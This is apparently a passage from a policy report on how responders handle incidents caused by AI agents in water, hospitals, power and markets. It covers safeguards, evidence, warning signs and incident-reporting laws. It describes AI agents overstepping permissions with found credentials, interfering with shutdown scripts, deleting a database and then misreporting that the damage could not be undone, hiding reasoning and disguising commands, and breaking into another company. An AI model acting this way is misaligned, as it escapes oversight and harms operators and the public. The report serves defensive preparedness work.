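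America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 also requires a broader emergency response plan from every community water system serving more than 3,300 people. This exempts most systems, though most Americans get their water from the larger ones. The plan must include procedures and equipment for a "malevolent act or natural hazard" that threatens the supply of safe drinking water. A utility can use the same tanks and valves whatever the cause, but an AI agent's uninstructed action is neither a malevolent act nor a natural hazard, so the utility could satisfy the law without considering what its own AI might do.

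In the invented water case, the guide would give the neighbouring district a reason to call CISA and the FBI, because the changed pump settings look like unauthorised access. The district's staff could then cut the connection to the shared control platform and run the pumps by hand. They would also have to check the settings at every station, since cutting the connection does not undo the agent's changes. The city utility would probably not open the guide, because its own water is running normally.

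### Hospitals

In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to hospitals in several countries and infected some medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates those devices, then backed a playbook by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. MITRE published the *Medical Device Cybersecurity Regional Incident Preparedness and Response Playbook* in 2018 and updated it in 2022. The playbook is voluntary. It covers cyber incidents involving devices such as infusion pumps, especially incidents that could affect many patients at once.

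MITRE advises hospitals to keep an inventory of their devices, know whom to contact at each manufacturer, and practise with other hospitals in the region. Many hospitals run emergencies under their own version of ICS, with a commander in charge. A security team can usually unplug an infected office computer at once, but not a machine that is keeping a patient alive, so doctors, nurses and device engineers need to be part of the decision to disconnect a device too.

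When computers fail, hospitals switch to downtime procedures. Staff write orders and notes on paper, carry test results by hand, and work from printed lists of patients and their drugs. The hospital may postpone operations or send ambulances elsewhere. Federal rules require a contingency plan for emergencies, such as fire, vandalism or system failure, that damage systems holding health records. A hospital can therefore start its plan without suspecting an attacker.

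Hospital staff have to notice that something has failed before they switch to paper forms. Suppose a hospital has an agent sort its backlog of lab requests, with no permission to cancel any. The agent starts cancelling tests it takes for duplicates, including some that doctors repeated on purpose. Every screen still works, so nobody switches to paper. By the time somebody does, the printed lists may come from records the agent has already altered. Staff would need a copy from before its first change, and they may not know when that was.

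Hospitals also have some of the best evidence on the problems caused by working manually. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 reports of safety events linked to computer downtime at a group of US hospitals. In nearly half, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or had none to follow. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so the share among all outages is probably lower.

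A longer test came in May 2024, when ransomware hit Ascension, which ran about 140 hospitals. Staff worked on paper for weeks, and the company finished restoring its records system in mid-June. The hospitals stayed open, but clinicians told KFF Health News about medication errors and late or lost lab results.

### Markets

US stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. Since 2013, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close has halted trading in all US stocks for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. Exchanges also keep each stock's price within a band around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

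Another safeguard works before a trade happens. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must automatically block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it repeats an earlier order. The broker, not the customer whose software is trading, must generally control these checks.

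If a trading agent starts sending huge orders that nobody asked for, the broker's system should block them just as it would block an order caused by a typing error, without anyone having to find the cause first. Power, water and hospitals have automatic protection for equipment, such as relays that disconnect an overloaded power line, but their incident plans mostly begin when a person recognises that something is wrong.

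These controls can also fail. An agent can lose a lot of money through many small orders that each look normal, or trade through several brokers that each see only their own share. The limits can also be badly set. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012, when the rule was already in force.

Automatic stops can also cause problems. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds on 24 August 2015. The pauses made it harder to price funds that held the paused stocks, which added to the confusion. Still, a market can usually close for 15 minutes, and exchanges have a standard procedure for reopening. Hospitals and water systems have to keep running, so they can copy the automatic trigger but need a safe fallback to switch to.

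| | Electricity | Water | Hospitals | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the plan | A malicious act or suspicious event; for the coordinator, any risk to the grid | A cyber incident, malevolent act or natural hazard | A cyber incident involving devices, or a failure of the records system | A price move or an order over a preset limit |
| Who decides | The power company; the reliability coordinator can overrule it | The utility, with federal help | The hospital's commander and clinicians | Software, using limits that people set in advance |
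| How the service continues | Backup control centre, manual switching, restart plans | Stored water and hand-operated pumps and valves | Paper records, postponed operations, diverted ambulances | It stops, then reopens by a set procedure |
| What an uninstructed AI action would do | Delay the incident report, but not the coordinator's orders | Leave the source unnoticed if the harm is elsewhere | Go unseen while screens work, and corrupt the paper backup | Trigger the limits if it is large, and slip under them if it is spread out |

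### The guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment and processes, such as pumps, turbines and chemical dosing. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries on using AI in OT. It is directly relevant to power and water, and less so to a hospital's records or a stock exchange.

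The agencies tell owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They recommend caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before the operators notice it. Changes that an AI recommends can go through the plant's usual approval process. If the AI updates the control instructions itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person has to step in. They also say that large language models, the technology behind most of today's agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

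They also want owners to send plant data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back to the equipment. A pump agent set up this way would receive tank levels and propose a schedule, which an operator would approve and enter. It could still propose a bad schedule, but it would have a much harder time reaching the neighbouring district's pumps. The utility would lose some of the benefit, since somebody would have to be awake to approve a change at the cheapest hour of the night.

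For fail-safe design, the agencies recommend deciding in advance how poor the AI's results must get before the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Owners should record a known good state and work out how to bypass or replace the AI. They should have the right to switch off AI features in equipment they buy, and should ask whether the equipment can run without a constant connection to the vendor. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can take inappropriate action. The agencies also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary machine, which would make it much easier to tell who or what changed a pump setting.

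The agencies tell owners to add steps to their response plans for attacks on the AI and for failures of the AI. An agent that oversteps its limits could count as a failure, but staff might not recognise it as one if all its parts are working and the power bill is falling. The advice on bypassing AI also reads as though the AI will stay bypassed. That is reasonable for a model that predicts when a generator will need repairs. But if an agent looks for another route when blocked, the bypass has to be something it can't reach, such as a physical switch.

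### Can staff still run the plant by hand?

Several attacks show that manual operation can work. In November 2023 hackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The water authority switched to manual control, and its customers kept their water. Arkansas City, Kansas, ran its water treatment plant by hand after a cyber incident in September 2024. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand.

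These cases are encouraging, but the conditions were fairly favourable. One American case involved a single pumping station and the other a small city's plant. The Ukrainian companies had staff who were used to working the equipment by hand. None of the operators had spent the preceding years with an AI doing their daily work.

The nine agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that operators can miss a safety problem if the AI misses it. They recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. Keeping a person in the loop also helps because it gives operators regular practice, but approving a schedule is only part of that practice. An operator who has clicked "accept" every night for two years may not remember how to balance pressure across a dozen pumping stations.

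Having too few staff may be a bigger problem than a lack of skill. If a utility cuts its night shift to one person because the agent does the scheduling, that person can't be at every station, however well trained. The agencies set no minimum number of staff for manual operation and no schedule for practising it. NERC's incident standard requires regular tests, but a company can meet it with a paper drill, which would not reveal that the night shift is too small. A utility could check whether it has enough staff by running its pumps by hand for a full day and night with only the people normally on duty.

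## How should responders size up a hazard nobody recognises?

Before a utility's staff switch to manual control, somebody has to judge, often with very little information, that the automated system has become dangerous. Fire crews make a similar judgement when they find an overturned lorry leaking a substance they can't identify. They have a written method for this, much of which would also work for assessing an AI agent.

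### How crews handle an unknown chemical

The method comes from the Emergency Response Guidebook, a manual for the first phase of a transport accident involving dangerous goods. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, wants a copy in every public emergency vehicle in the country. PHMSA's *Emergency Response Guidebook (ERG)* reports more than 18 million free copies so far. Crews use it only at the start, historically the first 30 minutes, according to Pfaff on the trade site Hazmat Nation.

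The instructions in the US Department of Transportation's *2020 Emergency Response Guidebook* (2020) begin with "Resist rushing in!" Crews approach from upwind and uphill, keep other people away, and then try to identify the cargo from a safe distance. They look for a placard, the diamond-shaped warning sign on the vehicle, using binoculars if they have them. They use the placard or a four-digit identification number to find the numbered guide for that kind of material. If several placards lead to different guides, they start with the one that requires the most protection.

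When there is no placard, or nobody knows what is leaking, the crew turns to Guide 111, whose current text the US agency NOAA publishes online as *Mixed Load/Unidentified Cargo* (2024). Following it, they keep everyone at least 100 metres (330 feet) away in all directions, or 800 metres (half a mile) if a tank is on fire. They don't touch the spilled material, and they remove anything nearby that could ignite it.

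The crew also calls for help. If the shipping papers are missing or nobody answers the number on them, the crew can ring a national line such as CHEMTREC, a 24-hour service the chemical industry set up in 1971. CHEMTREC connects crews with manufacturers, shippers and carriers, and holds more than six million safety data sheets. Callers don't need to know who made the substance. *Calling CHEMTREC* (2021), a procedure for dispatchers at Texas A&M's ambulance service, lists unidentified materials and unidentified shippers among the reasons to call. AI has no common hotline of this kind.

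Crews therefore protect people before they identify the substance, and switch to a more specific guide when they learn more. They do this because a perimeter that is too wide may close a road for an hour, while one that is too narrow may kill somebody. Acting early against an AI agent can do more harm than closing a road, because a hospital or a water supply may depend on the agent.

### Six questions for an unfamiliar AI system

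An AI agent has no hazard placard, so responders have to judge the danger from what it can do and what it is doing. The questions below are in the order a crew would usually need them answered. The crew can act on the early answers while the later questions are still open.

#### What can it reach?

What the agent can reach sets the perimeter. The operator lists the equipment, accounts and passwords available to the agent, and assumes it can use all of them until somebody has checked. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations reduce the risk in advance by limiting where they deploy an AI system, what tools it has and what permissions it holds. The operator could use the same three headings for a quick inventory.

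An old inventory may be incomplete. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a full description of an agent may need to include its memory, its connections to other agents, and the versions of its tools. Agents also combine tools and data sources while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing.

A victim can start by checking its own equipment. In the invented water case, the neighbouring district's staff can find out which of their pumps accept commands from outside. If they all do, the commander needs people at every pumping station. If the agent can reach only billing records, the technical staff can probably handle the incident alone.

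#### What is it doing now?

Responders need to know whether the harm is still growing and how long they have. If a tank will be empty in three hours, for example, that is the deadline for everything else. They should check both using something the AI system can't influence, such as a pressure gauge or a sample taken by hand.

An agent that looks idle may have tasks scheduled for later. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run as a personal assistant, keeps its scheduled tasks in a separate file. A responder who knew where to look could see what the agent was due to do later.

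#### Is there one copy or many?

If the same agent runs elsewhere, the other operators need a warning. The same odd behaviour in several places at once strongly suggests that it does. A single OpenClaw installation may also be running temporary subagents, which OpenClaw tracks in another file.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, describes how no single agent appears to be the cause when many interchangeable agents each carry out a small part of a harmful act, because removing any one of them might have changed nothing. Responders should therefore add up the effects of all the agents before deciding that any one of them is harmless.

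#### Does it undo human corrections?

If there is time, an operator can change a single setting that is safe to alter and check it a few minutes later. If the old value has come back, correcting settings one at a time will achieve little, and staff need to cut off the agent's ability to change them.

An agent that reverses a correction isn't necessarily resisting anyone. An ordinary scheduling program that recalculates every five minutes will overwrite a manual change, just as a thermostat turns the heating back on. A new administrator account or a change to the stop mechanism is a much more serious sign.

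#### Who or what directs it?

Someone should ask whether anybody gave the agent this task, who is logged in to its account, and what it has read recently. The answers determine whether the police need to look for a person and which company to call. On the first day the answers will often be unknown, and the crew should write that down and carry on. Hugging Face's investigators wrongly guessed that a hostile person was behind the intrusion of July 2026.

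#### What depends on it?

The crew needs to know what depends on the agent before anyone stops it, even if nobody yet knows who directs it. If nothing important depends on it, staff can stop it right away. If it keeps pressure up at a hospital, they need people at the pumps before they stop it.

### Evidence that separates the causes

*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon researcher at NIST's May workshop, notes that the cause of an AI failure is hard to determine from outside the system. Investigators also need records from inside it to tell whether the system malfunctioned, was hijacked, or did something it wasn't instructed to do.

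| Evidence | Malfunction | Hijack | Uninstructed action | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and material the agent received | Normal instructions, with wrong or missing data | A command from an intruder, or one hidden in an email or ticket | Nothing that tells it to take this action | Strong if the log is complete and the agent could not edit it |
| Credentials used | Usually its own | Its own or stolen ones, perhaps after an unfamiliar login | Perhaps ones it found while working | Good for which account acted, weak for who was behind it |
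| Outbound traffic | Usually normal | Perhaps contact with an attacker's machine | Perhaps searches of other networks, or files sent to outside storage | Good if separate equipment recorded it, though encryption can hide the contents |
| Recorded reasoning | A misread value or a mistaken assumption | Perhaps a mention of the planted instruction | Perhaps a plan to get around a limit | A useful lead, but weak proof |

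Credentials and traffic are usually the quickest to check, but they can look much the same whether an attacker is steering the agent or it is acting on its own. The agent's inputs are better for telling those two causes apart. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) similarly says that without a record of how an agent reached its decisions, it is difficult to tell afterwards whether someone planted an instruction or the agent made a harmful mistake. Ordinary debugging logs don't usually contain enough information to tell.

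*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. It groups causes into faults in how the developer built the system, problems in its surroundings such as a planted instruction, and errors in how the agent handled the task. The user's prompts help only with problems in the surroundings. The agent's recorded reasoning and its actions are among the few records that help with all three kinds of cause.

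That reasoning is the text a model writes while it works out what to do. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack used it to correct the motive both companies had announced. But Ezell and colleagues warned that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. They also cited an experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour. A written plan to get around a limit is therefore good evidence of an uninstructed action, but a harmless-looking record is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

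Gruber and Hilgert identified which OpenClaw files matter by copying the computer's disk after each action and comparing the copies. The richest source was the session transcript, which holds the conversation, the reasoning and every tool call. They sorted the agent's actions into those a user had instructed, those that came from the agent's interpretation of a request, those the agent had started itself, and those whose origin they could not determine. Emergency plans would benefit from including the last group, so that investigators can say when they don't know an action's origin.

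Their study also reports that OpenClaw writes some of its running logs to a temporary folder, which many computers empty when they restart, so a responder who unplugs the machine may destroy evidence. It also reports that the same input doesn't always produce the same actions and traces, so investigators who rerun the agent may fail to reproduce what happened.

HANSARD describes the general weakness of an agent's own records: "the record is produced by the suspects". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises operators to protect their logs and make any tampering visible. When several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their records consistent, but there may be no such party in an incident that crosses two utilities.

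Records also expire. In August 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Before an emergency, an operator should find out which terms apply to it, and as soon as one begins, it should ask the developer to preserve the records.

### Why the first step is often the same

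Suppose again that the pumps have stopped. The cause could be a stuck sensor, a planted instruction or an agent that rewrote its own pressure limit. In all three cases, staff can protect the water supply by switching the pumps to local control and checking the tank levels themselves. If they have enough people to run the pumps, they would lose little by doing this before anyone reads a log.

The later steps do depend on the cause. Gruetzemacher advises containing accidental and deliberate losses of control differently, which is a good reason to keep investigating after the first step.

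There are exceptions. If a burst main caused the low pressure, taking the agent off the pumps won't help, and somebody still has to find the leak. In an ordinary hack, a security team may also want to watch the intruder quietly before acting, to learn how far they have got. Waiting is reasonable when only data is at risk, but not when a hospital is running out of water.

### An exercise with an unknown attacker

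RAND, a US research organisation, tested how people would handle this kind of uncertainty in a national crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each run lasted about two hours and had two turns.

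In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred abroad. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

During the first turn, the players could not establish whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible for the attack. They also wanted to know whether it was an accident and whether more attacks would follow. If China had done it, they favoured a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. But if a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. In the second turn they learned who was responsible, but nobody knew what the agents were trying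 to achieve.

The players nevertheless found several steps they would take whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The reasoning is much the same as in Guide 111, although isolating a data centre could do far more damage than closing a road.

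RAND's designers withheld the attacker's identity, so the exercise is poor evidence of how long real investigators would need to establish it. The exercise also didn't test whether the no-regret steps would work, and in one of the four runs, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The result is most useful as a list of the information decision-makers would ask for, and a local commander would probably ask for much of it too.

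### When does it become an emergency?

Sizing up a hazard also means deciding whether to raise the alarm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) examined cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI. It found that governments and others had no common framework for analysing such events, no consensus on the best warning signs, and no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. It called for a shared definition, criteria for detection, and regular exercises. The federal practices of October 2026 have since supplied a definition of a control incident, but not a common scale of severity.

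Responders can lose time when they have no agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report on exercises they ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no such thresholds, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

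The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has proposed a list of warning signs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed the approach that intelligence agencies use to watch for preparations for war. Their seven indicators are:

- *Scheming*: secretly pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend while appearing to behave.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
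- *Deception*: creating false beliefs by misstating or leaving out important facts.
- *Self-preserving behaviour*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, permissions or help beyond its limits.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing the wrong goal, which had looked right in training.
- *Model and behaviour drift*: gradually losing safe behaviour during use.

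Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most useful of these to a control room, because staff can see unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. Goal misgeneralisation and drift are explanations that specialists might reach weeks later.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion couldn't be reversed, which delayed the recovery. They interpret this as an attempt to hide a mistake. A model can also make false statements without trying to hide anything, but either way, responders shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of the damage.

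The think tank also proposed warning levels from zero, where nobody has observed any of the indicators, to five, where control has broken down and large-scale harm is under way. The levels are hard to apply to a single event. The database case was isolated, which suits level two, but it also did measurable harm and was linked to three indicators, and both of those features appear under level four. The think tank meant the scale mainly for judging the state of AI as a whole, and it declined to say which level applies today.

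A utility can set its own simpler triggers, based on effects the night shift can see. It might call the emergency manager whenever pressure falls below a set figure, or whenever a pump setting reverts twice after someone corrects it.

### The objection that an agent may adapt

An AI agent might read the responders' messages and look for another way out. A chemical can't do this, although it may react violently with water or foam, as Guide 111 warns. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, described by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish its task. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not stop it in every model.

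The objection is right about the perimeter. A distance of 100 metres stays the same all night, whereas an agent that finds another password at 2 a.m. can reach more than it could at midnight. But the case for acting before anyone has identified the cause still holds, because waiting is, if anything, more dangerous when the agent can adapt. Somani and colleagues warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

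To adapt the method to an AI agent, responders should keep both the boundary and their own discussions out of its reach. Players in one of the RAND runs asked for trusted communications because they expected a rogue AI to have compromised the ordinary ones. Responders should also repeat the six questions after each step and use an independent reading to check that the step worked. Hazardous-materials crews already have instructions to reassess continually, and police officers and security teams are used to opponents who react to them.

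Assuming the worst every time would also cause unnecessary disruption, because many agents will stop as soon as somebody removes their access. The placard rule is a sensible compromise. A crew that sees conflicting signs starts with the most protective guide and relaxes its precautions as it learns more. A utility could likewise keep its agent away from the pumps until staff have found the cause, and restore control quickly if the cause is a stuck sensor.

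## How do responders get the facts from the company that built it?

A utility's night shift can see that a pump setting keeps changing back, but perhaps only the developer can tell whether the same model is doing this elsewhere. Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents, mainly to keep governments informed. They give developers days to report to a state or national office, which is too slow for a fire crew that needs answers within the hour because a hospital is short of water.

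The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

- *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, for example about a new way to trick a model. It helps everyone prevent incidents.
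- *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority after an event crosses a set threshold. It usually goes one way, and its purpose is oversight.
- *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it while it is happening.

The Forum warned that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond to them. The Forum also expects the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams to lead most responses. That suits an incident inside an AI company, but the people in charge of an incident at a water utility may never have spoken to the developer.

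### What a responder needs in the first hour

The crew can wait for a full explanation. It needs four things at once:

- *A person with the power to act.* Someone must answer at 2 a.m. and be allowed to cut off the agent's access without waking an executive.
- *The agent's permissions and dependencies.* The operator usually knows more about these than the developer does.
- *A way to stop it.* This includes how to confirm that it has stopped, and what it may leave behind.
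- *Whether other sites run the same version.* The developer needn't name its customers if it warns them itself.

In the hypothetical water case, the city utility, the developer and the host each have some of the facts. The commander would do better to get all three on one call than to call them one at a time. Some answers will be "we don't know yet", which is still useful if it comes with a time for the next update.

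### What the reporting laws require

| Law and status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services (OES); for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | The date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
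| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four items |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; postponement proposed | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | An initial report, which may be incomplete, then a full one |
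| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, voluntary | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The events, the harm, the model involved, the response and the cause, as far as known |
| US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA), final rule pending | A qualifying cyber incident at a covered infrastructure operator | 72 hours from reasonably believing it happened; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | The incident and its effects, the weaknesses used, and anything known about who was responsible |

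The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only the largest models reach. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm, which the law ties to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
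- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The 24-hour notice is the only part of the law that could alert a local fire department, but it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. On a literal reading, an event in which a hospital is running out of water wouldn't qualify unless patients had been injured or the agent had deceived its developer.

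New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This version brought the law closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for a report. The shorter deadline of 72 hours helps regulators, but it is still far too long for a crew to wait.

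The EU's duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as water supply, so an EU operator should check whether they apply to its supplier yet. The separate duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers who sign the code of practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Hugging Face intrusion looks closer to such a breach than to any category in California's law, but it is less clear whether the code covers a test of an unreleased model.

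CIRCIA would require the infrastructure operator that suffers an incident to report it. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes it as covering a broad range of owners and operators in 16 sectors. Mascellino reported that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which was still under White House review on 10 November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. In the water case, the neighbouring district would eventually have to report unexplained changes to its pumps, but the developer might not have to report anything.

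Under China's rules, by contrast, companies offering generative AI services must "promptly" stop illegal content or misuse when they find it, and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Those rules might not cover an agent that nobody misused, either.

### Why the July intrusion probably fell below the state thresholds

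The laws of California, New York and Illinois probably would not have required OpenAI to report that its agents broke into another company. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reaches this conclusion and adds that even for a reportable incident, those laws would require little more than a summary.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four categories require kinds of actual harm that the intrusion did not cause. The fourth category, deception, has several requirements. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but as of July, when the paper was written, nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was arguably not "designed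 to elicit" the behaviour, since it measured hacking on set tasks and OpenAI had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's OES, agreed, telling a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, the outside reviewers reported that some agents had disguised the commands they ran. This strengthens the argument that the agents deceived their developer, but does little to show a higher risk of mass casualties.

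Arnold and Llerena objected that the law requires a report only after a company knows whether an event involved deception or a higher risk, which the report is supposed to help the government find out. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The state's caution is reasonable, because many minor reports could hide the serious ones. But a four-item form takes a company little effort, so the state could set a lower threshold for it and keep the high one for longer reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggested.

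California may now change the law. OpenAI itself asked for a stronger version in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In November the state published recommendations, which are not yet law, to expand incident reporting and make companies prepare verified ways of shutting their models down (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

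### Why a report to the state doesn't reach the crew

If the Hugging Face intrusion had qualified, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it, because it linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. By 4 August, 22 days would have passed since Hugging Face cut the agents off.

The report would have gone into the confidential web portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review what developers send, and it or the attorney general may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That list doesn't include victims or local fire departments. The form has no question about how to stop the system or who else is running it. Cal OES's first annual report on these incidents is due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of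 the Business and Professions Code*.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a way to contact them whenever they release a new frontier model. A web form that staff check only on weekdays would probably meet this requirement. California requires robotaxi companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, but it has set no such limit for the companies that build the largest AI models.

The EU comes closer to requiring a direct call. Under the AI Act, an operator that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the company that supplied it, and then the authorities. This wouldn't help in the water case, because the city utility doesn't know of any incident.

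### Hotlines and sharing centres

Crews at a chemical incident can call CHEMTREC at any hour. The Frontier Model Forum runs an information-sharing channel, but it serves AI companies rather than emergency responders. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. Members may use this information to improve their response plans in advance. The Forum reported that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, though it gave few details. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum intends to try sharing with other leading AI companies first and is also exploring links with governments. Fire departments are therefore unlikely to get access soon.

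Covino and colleagues proposed an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which the major model and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt AI agents that hack. They also want a common format for alerts. With both in place, OpenAI might have recognised its own test a week earlier from a Hugging Face alert. The exchange would need a wider remit to cover agents that do harm without hacking.

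Their third idea is a lasting, verifiable identifier for any agent that deals with critical infrastructure. A district could then check its logs to identify the agent and know whom to call. But an agent that finds someone else's password, as the pump agent did, may appear in the logs under that person's name.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to spread warnings about AI security threats among infrastructure sectors. In September 2026, CISA was setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry and was close to filling hundreds of vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Local agencies can also use existing networks such as the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which could pass on a warning about a faulty agent as easily as one about a virus. Cal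 OES pays for California's public bodies to join.

CHEMTREC can keep a library of safety sheets because a chemical has the same properties wherever it spills. Each customer gives an AI agent different permissions, and these may change weekly, so a shared AI hotline would be useful mainly for connecting callers to the right people. It would need a current night-time number for every large developer and host.

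### The companies' objections

Companies worry, with some reason, that what they say in the first hour will end up in court. On 16 November, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company, blaming the intrusion on a lack of safeguards. Although the suit is about safeguards, a cautious lawyer at another company may still advise staff to say as little as possible to a victim. The Frontier Model Forum argued that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a formal duty to report.

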